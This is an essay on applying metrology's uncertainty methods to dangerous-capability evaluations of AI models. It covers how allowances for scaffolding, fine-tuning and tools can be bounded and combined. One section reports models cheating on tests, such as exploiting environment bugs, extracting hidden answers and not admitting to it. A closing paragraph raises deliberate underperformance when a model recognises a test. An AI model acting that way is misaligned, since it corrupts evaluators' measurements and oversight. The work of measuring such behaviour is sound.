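Whether a distribution is flat depends on the scale. Suppose an expert says only that better elicitation would multiply a model's time horizon by between 1 and 9. If the distribution is flat in the multiplier, the midpoint is 5, and a measured horizon of 50 minutes is corrected to 250 minutes. If it is flat in the logarithm of the multiplier, the midpoint is 3, because going from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 9 are both a tripling, and the corrected horizon is 150 minutes.

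The choice of scale also changes the probability of crossing a threshold. The multiplier has a 50% chance of exceeding 5 on the ordinary scale and a 27% chance on the logarithmic one. The expert has given no opinion that favours either figure.

(The value 3 is the median on the logarithmic scale, with even odds on either side. The average multiplier is 8/ln 9, or about 3.6, because the large multipliers pull it up. An evaluator who uses the logarithmic scale has to state which of the two is the correction.)

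The scale hardly matters when the range is narrow. For the earlier range of 1.2 to 1.8, the midpoint is 1.50 on a linear scale and 1.47 on a logarithmic one. For a score between 30 and 50%, using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) moves the midpoint only from 40% to 39.6%. The difference becomes serious when the upper bound is several times the lower one, as it may be for stolen weights or for a cyber test with a small token budget.

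An evaluator can choose between the logarithmic and ordinary scales by asking the expert for a median as well as the two bounds. If the bounds on the multiplier are 1 and 9, a median of 3 fits the logarithmic scale and a median of 5 fits the ordinary one. The logarithmic scale seems the better default for time horizons and training compute, because people usually describe gains in them as multiples.

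### Gains with no defensible upper bound

An expert who will not call any upper bound practically certain may still say that a gain above some level is unlikely.

The GUM has a precedent in titration, where a chemist adds a reagent to a solution until a signal shows that the reaction is complete. The chemist always adds slightly too much. The GUM advises assuming a distribution for the excess and using its average as the correction. One suggested shape is the upper half of a normal distribution, which starts at zero and has no upper limit.

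Another candidate is the exponential distribution, whose density falls by the same proportion with each further point of gain. According to DSPRelated's *Exponential Distribution*, it has the maximum entropy of all distributions with a fixed starting value, no upper limit and a finite average. It would suit an expert who can state only an average gain.

Suppose the expert is 95% sure that scaffolding would add less than 20 points to the 30% score. The half-normal distribution then has an average of 8.1 points and a standard uncertainty of 6.2. For the exponential distribution, both figures are 6.7. The estimated score plus two standard uncertainties is about 50% in both cases, but the exponential has a longer tail, with a 1% chance of a gain above 31 points, compared with 26 for the half-normal.

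A common choice for multipliers is the lognormal distribution, which is a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale. With a median of 3 and a 5% chance of a multiplier above 9, it gives a 1% chance of one above 14. But because the distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, it also gives a 5% chance of a multiplier below 1, which would mean that better elicitation made the model worse. The evaluator can avoid this by applying the lognormal to the gain, which is the multiplier minus 1.

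Some distributions have tails so heavy that the GUM's method does not work for them. If each doubling of the gain cuts the probability of exceeding it only to a quarter of its previous value, the standard deviation is infinite. The evaluator then has no standard uncertainty to combine with the other terms, but can still report the gain that has a 5% chance of being exceeded.

A long tail replaces the upper bound with an assumption about how quickly large gains become unlikely, and experts have little evidence about that either. JCGM warns that 99% intervals are especially hard to justify because laboratories know little about the extremes of their distributions. A compromise is to keep the rectangular distribution but treat its upper bound as uncertain. *Rectangular Distribution Whose End-points Are Not Exactly Known* (Kacker and Lawrence, 2010) shows that inexact end-points turn the rectangle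 into a trapezoid with curved sides.

If the upper bound in the running example could lie anywhere between 20 and 40 points, the correction rises from 10 to 15 points and the standard uncertainty from 5.8 to 9.3. The estimate plus 2u is then about 64%, and the gain has a 31% chance of exceeding the old limit of 20 points. Allowing for uncertainty in the bound seems a better response to experts' overconfidence than changing the distribution's shape within the same bounds, because it moves the estimate as well as widening the interval.

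### When cheating inflates the score

All these distributions treat the measured score as a floor, but a model can also inflate its score by cheating. METR (2026) found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

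| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The scoring rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The figure of over 270 hours lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so it is a poor upper bound. Using it as one would also bring back the problem of scale, because the midpoint between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 141 hours on the ordinary scale and 55 on the logarithmic one.

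METR judged from other evidence, benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment best fits the lowest of the three figures, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

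Models also cheat in cyber tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, another AI model reviewed the record of each run for actions out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
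| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, so an evaluator cannot predict a model's cheating rate from its general ability. An evaluator also cannot rely on asking the model, because the models did not reliably admit to cheating.

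An evaluator cannot subtract these rates from a score, because they count attempts, not successes, but the rates can help set bounds. Suppose 12.6% of the runs behind the 30% score involved an attempt to cheat, and the testers did not check which of those runs counted as successes. If none did, the score stays at 30%. If all did, and the model would have failed them without cheating, its real score is 17.4%. A rectangular distribution between these limits gives a correction of −6.3 points with a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points.

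Adding this to the original rectangle for scaffolding gives an estimate of 33.7%. If the two effects are independent, the standard uncertainty is 6.8 points and the estimate plus 2u is 47.3%, compared with 51.5% before. They may not be independent, because METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats.

If the testers find the cheating and count those runs as failures, the score needs correcting upward instead of downward. The model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so its real score lies between 30% and 42.6%. The cheating then becomes part of the elicitation shortfall, which testers may be able to reduce by rerunning the tasks with a reworded prompt or with the loophole closed.

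AISI reviews run records by hand for all its published capability results, and to its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them. For an evaluator who does the same, the remaining downward correction should be small, but it is not zero. AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect.

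## Can allowances for scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools be combined into one figure?

If an expert has estimated a range for the gain from better scaffolding, from fine-tuning and from better tools, an evaluator can combine the three ranges with simple arithmetic. The result depends heavily on whether the expert is likely to be wrong in the same direction on all three, and on whether one improvement changes how much another adds.

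### An invented budget

In this invented example, testers measure a 50% time horizon of 4 hours. An expert then gives bounds on how much each improvement would multiply that horizon for a specified actor. Each range is uniform on a log scale, which suits multipliers. Taking logarithms also turns the product of the multipliers into a sum. JCGM recommends this for such formulas because the usual rule for combining uncertainties then applies exactly.

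| Line | Type | Range | Middle value | u (natural logarithm) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured time horizon | A | | 4 hours | 0.30 | 37% |
| Scaffolding | B | 1 to 2 | × 1.41 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | B | 1 to 3 | × 1.73 | 0.32 | 41% |
| Tools | B | 1 to 1.5 | × 1.22 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Combined, if independent | | | 12 hours | 0.49 | 100% |

A standard uncertainty of 0.30 in the logarithm means a factor of about 1.35 in either direction. Real measurements can be less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard uncertainty is about 0.39.

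The three middle values multiply to 3, so the corrected horizon is 12 hours. The combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the summed squares, is 0.49, and a coverage factor of 2 gives an interval from 4.5 to 32 hours. A developer that has to add safeguards when the upper end passes 40 hours would not have to add them for this model.

### A correlation nobody has measured

That calculation assumes the three judgments are independent. When they are not, clause 5.2 of the GUM adds a term for each pair of inputs. In this budget, the term is twice the product of the two standard uncertainties and their correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to +1. If r is 1 for every pair of judged lines, their uncertainties add up to 0.63. Combining this with the measured 0.30 gives 0.70, which widens the interval to between 2.9 and 49 hours. The estimate is still 12 hours, but the wider interval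 means the developer has to add safeguards.

JCGM illustrates the problem with ten resistors calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 100 milliohms. If the standard's value is wrong, the calibrated values of all ten resistors are wrong in the same direction. Their combined uncertainty when connected in series is therefore 1 ohm, but treating their errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms.

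If the same expert judges the multipliers for scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools, and tends to underestimate what clever engineers can do, all three ranges will be too low. A technique the expert has never heard of may also affect several multipliers at once. For example, someone who learns how a model was trained to manage its memory can use that knowledge to write a better scaffold and choose better training data. The model may also have more unused ability than the expert supposes, in which case every method of drawing it out will work better than expected.

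A correlation well below 1 can change the decision. If the correlation r is the same for each pair, the upper end of the interval reaches 40 hours when r is about 0.48. At 0.4 it is 39 hours, and no expert could justify choosing 0.4 over 0.5, or 0.5 over 0.4.

JCGM suggests making the common cause a separate input. If a laboratory uses one thermometer for two corrections, it can list the thermometer's error once and treat the two corrections as independent. An evaluator could likewise add a line for the expert's general optimism or pessimism about elicitation, but someone would still have to judge how large it is. If the shared cause accounts for half the variance of each judged line, r is 0.5 and the upper end is just over 40 hours.

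JCGM prefers an experiment where feasible. An evaluator could measure all three gains on a dozen models and see whether a model that gains more than expected from scaffolding also gains more from fine-tuning. No such data appear to exist for current frontier models.

### When one improvement changes another

Correlation between the expert's errors only affects the width of the interval. The improvements can also interact, which changes the estimate itself. A fine-tuned model may already plan and check its work, so a scaffold that makes it do so adds little. In other cases, a model may need fine-tuning before it can use a tool.

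The budget can include the interaction between improvements as a fourth multiplier. If the improvements overlap, so that their combined effect is between half and all of the product of their separate multipliers, the estimate falls to 8.5 hours, with an interval of 2.9 to 25. If they reinforce each other by a factor of 1 to 2, the estimate rises to 17 hours, with an interval of 5.8 to 49. The decision therefore depends on the direction of the interaction, even if all the judgments are independent.

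Few experiments vary two of these factors together. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* that researchers have typically studied prompts and fine-tuning separately. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) varied both fine-tuning and scaffolding in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They asked two sizes of a coding model to write missing pieces of Django, a large web framework. They tested each size with and without fine-tuning on records of software repair, and with and without a scaffold that allowed ten steps.

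| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Scaffold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 52.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.1% | 66.6% | 8.6% | 39.6% |

With the scaffold, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from 0.0% to 24.5%. Without it, fine-tuning lowered the score by 47 points, and many of the failures occurred because the fine-tuned model wrapped its code in markup that the grader could not read. For the larger model, fine-tuning added 31 points with the scaffold and 2.5 without. No single multiplier for fine-tuning fits the results both with and without the scaffold, and no multiplier can account for the smaller model's rise from 0.0%.

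The scaffold lowered three of the four scores, partly because ten steps were too few. With 75 steps, the larger fine-tuned model scored 63.5%. An actor free to choose would take the best combination in each row, gaining nothing over the plain small model and 2.5 points over the plain large one. These are older, small models, and the fine-tuning was for a different task, so the effect sizes should not be applied to a frontier model.

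*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested prompting and fine-tuning on a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which had to answer questions using only a supplied document. A prompt that told the model to check claims before answering had no significant effect, and fine-tuning alone added little, but together they raised the score by 17.7 points to 72.7%. The fine-tuning had taught the model to follow that kind of prompt. An evaluator who measured the two gains separately and multiplied them would have missed most of the improvement. The company that built the model ran the tests, so an independent repeat would be useful.

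Studies of prompts and fine-tuning give mixed evidence on whether their gains overlap. In *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024), optimising both gave the best result for seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, which shows that the gains do not overlap completely but not that they multiply. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025), a chemistry study, describes the two as synergistic, but also reports that each brings diminishing returns once the other is in place, which counts as an overlap in this budget.

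Comparing scaffolds across differently trained models gives indirect evidence on whether allowances for scaffolding and fine-tuning can be combined. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small coding models in six scaffolds on the same 100 software-repair tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 22 tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold and 63 in OpenHands, while GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 51 to 42 with the same change. Runs that stalled, repeated themselves or exhausted their budget made up 95% of Qwen's failures in SWE-agent and 32% in OpenHands. Devstral-Small, which its makers developed with the OpenHands maintainers, solved 54 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent.

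In a standard analysis of variance on the 18 scores, the scaffold accounts for 56% of the variation, the model for 10% and the particular pairing of the two for 34%. Chance would produce a pairing share of only about 5%. Zhao and colleagues ran each pairing once and some scaffolds had their own limits, so small differences between pairings mean little. The overall pairing effect is still too large to ignore. The effect is probably smaller for frontier models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one of three larger models lost 6 to 8 points in a scaffold that suited the other two.

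For a frontier model already trained as an agent, it seems better to assume by default that the gains from scaffolding and fine-tuning overlap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that newer models' results vary less across scaffolds, which fits this assumption. Tools are more likely to reinforce the gains from fine-tuning, particularly unfamiliar tools that the model has to learn to use.

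METR's 2024 experiment cannot settle the question, although it covered all three kinds of improvement. METR improved the scaffold only for the last version of GPT-4. Nobody ran the raw model in the best scaffold, so there is no way to tell whether the 8 points from scaffolding would have been 2 or 20 without OpenAI's training. JCGM allows laboratories to find how sensitive a result is to each input by changing one input at a time, but this gives only a first-order approximation and cannot detect interactions. To detect them, an evaluator needs to test all four combinations of two factors, or all eight combinations of three.

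### Counting the same gain twice

Clause 4.3.10 of the GUM warns against double counting. If an effect already contributes to the scatter of the measurements, the judged term should cover only the part of the effect that the scatter leaves out. If the testers ran the model in several scaffolds and pooled the results, the measured uncertainty of 0.30 already includes some of the uncertainty about scaffolding. Ignoring this overlap makes little difference here, since removing the scaffolding uncertainty altogether lowers the combined figure only from 0.49 to 0.45.

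Counting a correction twice causes a larger error. If the 4-hour result came from a scaffold that already included the improvements the expert had in mind, the corrected horizon should be 8.5 hours instead of 12.

It is easy to count the same gain more than once, because published gains seldom belong to just one allowance. METR's 8-point gain came from scaffolding, tools and a fine-tuned reward model together, so an expert who consults it for each allowance has used it three times. The gain from Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools, likewise belongs under both fine-tuning and tools.

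A separate allowance for the token budget would also overlap with the one for scaffolding. Vats and Golev found that scaffolds differed by up to 40 times in the tokens they used per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Under a fixed token limit, switching from the second scaffold to the first has much the same effect as doubling the limit.

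An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by asking for one range that covers scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools together. An expert who gives separate gains of 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1.5 has implied a total of 1 to 9, since the gains multiply, and may well think 9 is too high. If the same expert gives 1 to 5 for the combined gain, the corrected horizon is 8.9 hours, with an interval of 3 to 27 hours. The evaluator no longer has to estimate correlations or interactions, because the expert has taken them into account, however roughly. A second team can also test the range directly by using all three methods at once. The disadvantage is that this single judgment accounts for 71% of the variance.

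### When one judgment dominates

A coverage factor of 2 no longer gives roughly 95% coverage when one rectangular distribution dominates the combined uncertainty. D'Agostini and Raso treat the combined distribution as nearly normal for most physics results, but advise calculating it in full when an important input is far from normal.

The approximation works well in the original budget. If the actor has stolen the weights and the expert widens the range for fine-tuning from 1–3 to 1–10, the corrected horizon rises to 22 hours, and fine-tuning accounts for 75% of the variance. The interval for a coverage factor of 2 runs from 4.7 to 101 hours and contains about 97% of the distribution.

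Although the budget has four lines, it mostly reflects one expert's opinion about fine-tuning, which is a much bigger problem than the slightly excessive coverage. Repeating the test until the measurement was perfect would reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 0.77 to 0.70, and knowing the gains from scaffolding and tools exactly would reduce it only to 0.73.

### Monte Carlo calculation

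Monte Carlo simulation is the usual remedy when a distribution is not normal. JCGM (2008) recommends it in its supplement on the method when, for example, inputs have very unequal uncertainties or asymmetric distributions. In this budget, the computer multiplies each draw of the measured horizon by a draw of each of the three multipliers, and the middle 95% of the products gives the interval.

The table compares the simple method with the intervals that a long Monte Carlo run would approach.

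| Assumptions | Middle estimate | Coverage factor of 2 | 95% of the full distribution | Chance of exceeding 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged gains independent | 12 hours | 4.5 to 32 | 4.6 to 31 | 0.6% |
| Judged gains fully correlated | 12 hours | 2.9 to 49 | 3.4 to 42 | 3.4% |
| Independent, fine-tuning 1 to 10 | 22 hours | 4.7 to 101 | 5.4 to 89 | 24% |

(The middle estimates are medians. JCGM's supplement uses the mean, which is about 13.6 hours in the first row and 15.2 in the second, so on this scale correlation also raises the estimate.)

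The method corrects the shape of the distribution and the coverage of the interval, but it does not correct errors in the judgments used as inputs or in the choice of formula. JCGM notes that a formula and a set of input distributions determine a single output distribution, so extra draws only calculate it more precisely. If the expert's upper bound for fine-tuning should have been 10 instead of 3, a million draws from the narrower range will still put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at 0.6%. If the gains overlap and the formula multiplies them, every draw is likely to be too high.

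The expert has to specify more when the inputs are dependent, because the computer must draw the three multipliers together from a joint distribution that describes how they vary with one another. A correlation coefficient does not fully determine that distribution. Two joint distributions with the same correlations can differ in how often all three gains are large at once, which are the cases that take the model past 40 hours.

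An evaluator can still use the method to see which assumptions matter. In the invented budget, the upper end of the interval ranges from 25 hours if the gains overlap to 49 hours if they reinforce each other or if the expert's errors are fully correlated. Testing the model in question with scaffolding, with fine-tuning, with both and with neither would narrow that range more than any refinement of the calculation.

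## Should ignorance about untried methods be given a probability distribution at all?

The calculations so far assume that an expert knows enough to supply a distribution. JCGM requires the laboratory to have recognised the effect, because an unrecognised one "cannot be taken into account" (clause 3.3.2), although it still adds to the error. The judgment usually rests on "comparatively reliable information" (3.3.5). To use the rectangular rule, the expert must also be practically certain that the value lies within the bounds (4.3.7).

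### Which untried methods meet the conditions

| Methods | Recognised effect | Comparatively reliable information | Practically certain bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scaffolds | Yes | Good for coding, thin for dangerous tasks | Defensible if the first scaffold suited the model |
| Known fine-tuning methods | Yes | Mostly held by developers | Doubtful for outsiders |
| Methods not yet invented | Only as a class | Past rates of progress | No |

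Correcting for known scaffolds comes closest to an ordinary laboratory correction. Several studies show how much scores vary between mature coding scaffolds, so an expert can start from data. But bounds based on those studies would have been badly wrong for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where the Standard harness discarded reasoning that the model relied on. A range should not cover mistakes such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. JCGM calls these blunders and does not intend uncertainty figures to account for them.

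The effect of fine-tuning is just as well recognised, but there is much less public evidence about its size. OpenAI's training of gpt-oss is the main published attempt by a developer to find the worst case. A developer that had done the same with its last five models might have enough information to satisfy JCGM's conditions, but an outside evaluator who gave the same range after reading one or two papers would mostly be guessing.

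A probability distribution is hard to justify for methods that nobody has invented, because testers know that better methods will appear but not what those methods will do. The best argument that this knowledge is enough to justify one comes from clause E.4.4, where JCGM discusses an error that stays the same however often the laboratory repeats the measurement. In its example, the laboratory calculates a quantity from a power series, a sum of infinitely many terms, and knows the later terms only inexactly. JCGM allows a distribution for the resulting error, "however simply constructed", if the laboratory has reason to think the error could exist and matter.

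But someone who stops a series early often knows how fast the remaining terms shrink. If each term is at most half the one before, everything left out adds up to no more than the last term included. Elicitation has no such rule, and the next method may add more than the last. Past rates of progress give some information, but they are averages over many techniques and models. They do not give a practically certain upper bound for one model, so the rectangular rule does not apply.

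The evaluator also has to have searched for untried methods before treating any as unknown. JCGM assumes that a laboratory has made "every effort" to identify significant effects, so a published technique that the testers never read about does not count as unknown.

### The case for a number

JCGM openly bases Type B evaluation on degree of belief, which it explains with a bet. A person gives an event a probability of one half if they are equally willing to bet for or against it to win the same small sum. An evaluator can use the same bet to check an expert's distribution. If the expert would much rather bet on a value below the median than above it, the distribution does not express their belief.

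The physicist Giulio D'Agostini (1998), in *Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors*, argues that Type B evaluation makes sense only on this reading, and that every measurement relies on prior knowledge. He imagines someone who measures a page twice and gets results 0.3 mm apart. The standard formula for small samples, which uses only those two numbers, gives an uncertainty of 9.5 cm at 99.9% confidence. He writes that any carpenter would laugh at that, because a carpenter knows how far off a ruler can be. He also thinks an uncertainty figure can be off by 20%, 30% or even 50% without spoiling a measurement.

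The carpenter, however, has measured many boards and found out which ones fitted, whereas people who elicit AI models seldom get such feedback. D'Agostini also objects to default distributions, which he says give an "illusion of objectivity", and would have the expert state personal odds instead. His argument therefore supports asking an expert about elicitation, but not automatically assuming a uniform distribution between the bounds the expert gives.

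A practical argument for a number is also that leaving the elicitation term out has the same effect as setting it to zero. In the invented budget from the previous section, testers measured a time horizon of 4 hours, and the developer had to add safeguards if the upper end of the interval passed 40 hours. Without the judged gains, the interval runs from 2.2 to 7.3 hours and the model looks safely below the threshold. JCGM lets a laboratory ignore a correction if it is insignificant, but somebody has to judge that it is insignificant. An evaluator can avoid that judgment by claiming only "4 hours with the methods listed", but the decision-maker then has to supply an allowance for untried methods and may not realise that one is missing.

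### The frequentist objection

A speaker from New Zealand's measurement standards laboratory used a coin to explain the opposing view in a talk to the CCT (2014), the international consultative committee for thermometry. Before the toss, everyone agrees the probability of heads is 50%. Most people give the same answer after the coin has landed and is hidden under a hand. A strict frequentist accepts only the first answer, because they take probability to describe how often something happens in a repeatable process, and the hidden coin already lies one way up.

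Like the covered coin, a model's shortfall with known methods has a fixed value, which testers could find by trying those methods. The methods somebody will invent by next April are more like the result of a future election. Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, point out that a frequentist would have refused to put a probability on Barack Obama's re-election, since nobody could repeat the election. A Bayesian, who treats probability as degree of belief, would have given one.

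Willink and White object to mixing the two kinds of probability because people use uncertainties to make decisions. They want 95% intervals to contain the true value 95% of the time and to be as narrow as possible, and an expert's sincere belief doesn't guarantee either property.

Their medical example shows when prior information is uncontroversial. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 80 with the disease and 990 without it test positive, so about 7.5% of those who test positive have the disease. Every statistician accepts this calculation because the 1% is known. If a patient has symptoms, the starting probability should be higher than 1%, but it is unclear how much higher or who should decide. For elicitation, the equivalent of the 1% would be the share of evaluations that miss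 a large gain, which nobody appears to have measured.

Frequentists can accept Type B terms. An engineering textbook that Willink and White quote treats a systematic error as a single draw from a population of possible errors. An evaluator could likewise treat one test's shortfall as a draw from the shortfalls of similar tests. This works for known scaffolds, where researchers can test many models twice. For methods not yet invented, the population would consist of past surprises, and the evaluator would have to assume that future surprises will be of similar size.

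Willink and White also describe a failure of belief-based intervals. When a quantity is a magnitude, which cannot be negative, and its true value is close to zero, the method in the GUM's first supplement can produce 95% intervals that miss the true value every time. Something similar can happen with elicitation. If an expert gives a gain of 0 to 20 points and the evaluator assumes a uniform distribution, the middle 95% runs from 0.5 to 19.5. For a model whose testers had already found everything, the true gain is zero, so the interval always misses it. That error is on the cautious side, and an interval that starts at zero avoids it, but the stated 95% would still be wrong for such models.

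### What a flat distribution adds to the bounds

An expert who gives only bounds hasn't said where the value lies between them. An evaluator who turns those bounds into a flat distribution adds the claim that the value is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same width between them. This added claim becomes stronger when several such distributions are combined.

In the invented budget, the expert's factors for scaffolding, fine-tuning and tools allow a combined gain from 1 to 9. If each factor is flat on a logarithmic scale and they are independent, the chance that the combined gain exceeds 6 is 3.6%. A single flat distribution from 1 to 9 on the same scale gives 18%. Both have the same bounds, and the expert has not said that a gain above 6 is unlikely. The low figure comes from assuming that the three factors are unlikely to be high together.

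### The attempt to revise the GUM

Metrologists argued for years about the two meanings of probability when JCGM tried to revise the GUM. Willink and White trace the problem to a 1980 working group, which in their reading treated all uncertainties as properties of measurement errors. The GUM later used degrees of belief for Type B evaluations and kept frequentist methods for Type A. JCGM's supplements of 2008 and 2011 then used distributions that describe a state of knowledge for both types, and JCGM set out to revise the GUM to match.

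This would have affected how an expert expresses doubt. INRIM, Italy's metrology institute, explained in slides from 2014 that uncertainties in the current GUM are estimates and have degrees of freedom, while those in the supplements are exact properties of a distribution and have none. An expert using the current guide can give a standard uncertainty and add that it is only 50% reliable, but under the supplements would have to include that doubt in the distribution itself.

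*Report on the GUM Online Survey* (Bich, 2012) found that only about a quarter of respondents to an early survey understood the proposal to make Type A evaluations Bayesian, but almost all of those who did favoured it. Walter Bich, who led the working group, called the overall result encouraging "apart from two well-known opposers", but warned that about sixty people could not represent all the GUM's users.

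The warning was justified. JCGM circulated a Bayesian draft in December 2014, and AIST, a Japanese research institute, counts 905 comments on it, most of them negative. Juris Meija, who represented the chemists' union IUPAC in the working group, writes in *Guides in Metrology* that the great majority strongly opposed replacing the existing guide. He reports that IUPAC, the standards body ISO and the national institutes of the United States, Germany, Canada and France held similar opinions. Many thought the existing guide was good enough and that replacing it would impose a disproportionate cost on laboratories. Some raised technical problems involving small numbers of observations.

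White's *In pursuit of a fit-for-purpose uncertainty guide* (2016) called the move to states of knowledge "misguided" and recommended a revision that would allow all forms of statistical inference. Bich told JCGM in 2017 that the draft needed a radical revamp, if not a complete rewrite. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer argue in *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution* (2020) that JCGM's documents undermined the GUM's practical concept of uncertainty by returning to the older practice of stating possible error relative to a true value.

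Neither outcome would have settled the question for elicitation. The draft mainly changed Type A evaluations, and its rejection left the 2008 text in force, including the passages that base Type B evaluations on degree of belief. The CCT speaker opposed the draft but acknowledged that the Bayesian approach applies more widely and gives people a formal way to use prior information. It also lets them revise a poor first judgment as results arrive, the way insurers adjust premiums after each year's claims. An evaluator could revise an elicitation allowance in the same way, but only if someone keeps testing old models with new methods.

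### Carrying the bounds through the calculation

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a distribution can calculate with the bounds alone. In interval arithmetic, the lowest values of all the inputs give the lowest result and the highest values give the highest. In the invented budget, multiplying a measured horizon of 2.2 to 7.3 hours by a combined gain of 1 to 9 gives a range of 2.2 to 66 hours. This requires no assumption about the distribution's shape or whether the expert's errors are correlated. But the range includes the 40-hour threshold, and the evaluator can't say how likely the model is to be above it.

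Intervals also widen quickly as terms accumulate. Ten errors of at most 1 point each give an interval of plus or minus 10 points, because it has to cover the case where all ten reach their limits in the same direction. The GUM's method, with independent rectangular distributions and a coverage factor of 2, gives plus or minus 3.7 points.

A probability box keeps more of the information. The evaluator uses an ordinary distribution for the measured horizon, where there are data, and only bounds for the judged gain, then calculates the lowest and highest possible probability of exceeding any given threshold. If the gain is always 1, the chance that the model is above 40 hours is practically zero. If the gain is always 9, the model is above 40 hours whenever its true horizon with the testers' methods is above 4.4 hours, which has a probability of 36%. The evaluator therefore reports a chance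 of between 0 and 36%. The earlier calculation gave 0.6%, but that precision came largely from assuming the distributions' shapes and their independence.

The box narrows if the expert can give more information. The figures below assume that the size of the gain does not depend on the chance error in the test.

| What the expert says about the combined gain | Chance of exceeding 40 hours |
|---|---|
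| Certainly between 1 and 9 | 0 to 36% |
| The same, with at least an even chance of being below 3 | 0 to 18% |
| The same, with at least a 90% chance of being below 5 | 0 to 5% |
| Only a 90% chance of being between 1 and 9, nothing known beyond that | 0 to 43% |

The main drawback is that the decision-maker needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities. A cautious developer could use the upper figure, but would then often add safeguards to models that did not need them. The method also can't correct bounds that are too narrow. If the expert has no upper bound, as with methods not yet invented, the box runs from practically zero to 100%, which accurately reflects the expert's ignorance but does not help anyone decide.

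### Stronger testers and written judgments

An evaluator can use a bounding adversary instead of judging the gain. Redwood Research describes this as a team stronger than the attacker. If such a team reached 15 hours with the model in the example, the evaluator could report 15 hours as an upper estimate for that attacker, well below the 40-hour threshold. This requires skilled staff, time and deep access to the model at every retest.

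A written judgment takes much less work. For the same model, the evaluator might write that 40 hours is unlikely with known scaffolds and fine-tuning, give the reasons, and decline to estimate the effect of later methods. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (2025) discusses a proposal to define measurement uncertainty as "the doubt about the true value of the measurand". Under that definition, words could arguably express uncertainty too. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, which is a serious problem near a threshold. The evaluator also can't combine the word with the measured uncertainty or check later how often such judgments were right.

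Whether to use a probability distribution depends on the method. A distribution is reasonable for known scaffolds when the expert has relevant data. For fine-tuning, an outside evaluator would do better to report a probability box, and to ask for a stronger test if the box is too wide to support a decision. No calculation gives a useful figure for methods not yet invented, so the evaluator should date the result, state in words that it excludes later methods, and test again as they appear.

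A model may also underperform deliberately. Past elicitation gains do not show how large this effect could be, because a model that recognises a test could hold back by any amount under every scaffold. If a better scaffold did not improve its results, the evaluator could not tell whether the first test had measured its full capability or the model was still holding back.

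## What should the written record of the judgment contain?

In the invented budget, the line for fine-tuning has a middle value of 1.73 and a standard uncertainty of 0.32. A reader who has only those two numbers cannot check them, or revise them properly once somebody has fine-tuned the model and measured the gain. Laboratories have the same problem with every judged term, and clause 7 of the GUM deals with it.

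### Enough to redo and update the result

JCGM recommends that a laboratory describe its calculation, list every source of uncertainty, explain how it evaluated each one, and give the origin of all corrections and constants. Someone else should be able to repeat the calculation from the report. If in doubt, the laboratory should provide too much information rather than too little. JCGM suggests that the laboratory check whether a reader could update the result "if new information or data become available".

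The fuller list in clause 7.2 begins with a complete definition of the measurand. For each input, the laboratory gives the estimate, its standard uncertainty and its degrees of freedom, and explains how it obtained them. It also gives the formula, any correlations, and the coverage factor with its approximate level of confidence. JCGM advises against writing a standard uncertainty after a ± sign, because readers may mistake it for a much wider interval.

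ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires part of this. Laboratories must identify the contributions to their measurement uncertainty and account for the significant ones. If a test method does not allow a rigorous evaluation of the uncertainty, the laboratory must still estimate it from theory or experience.

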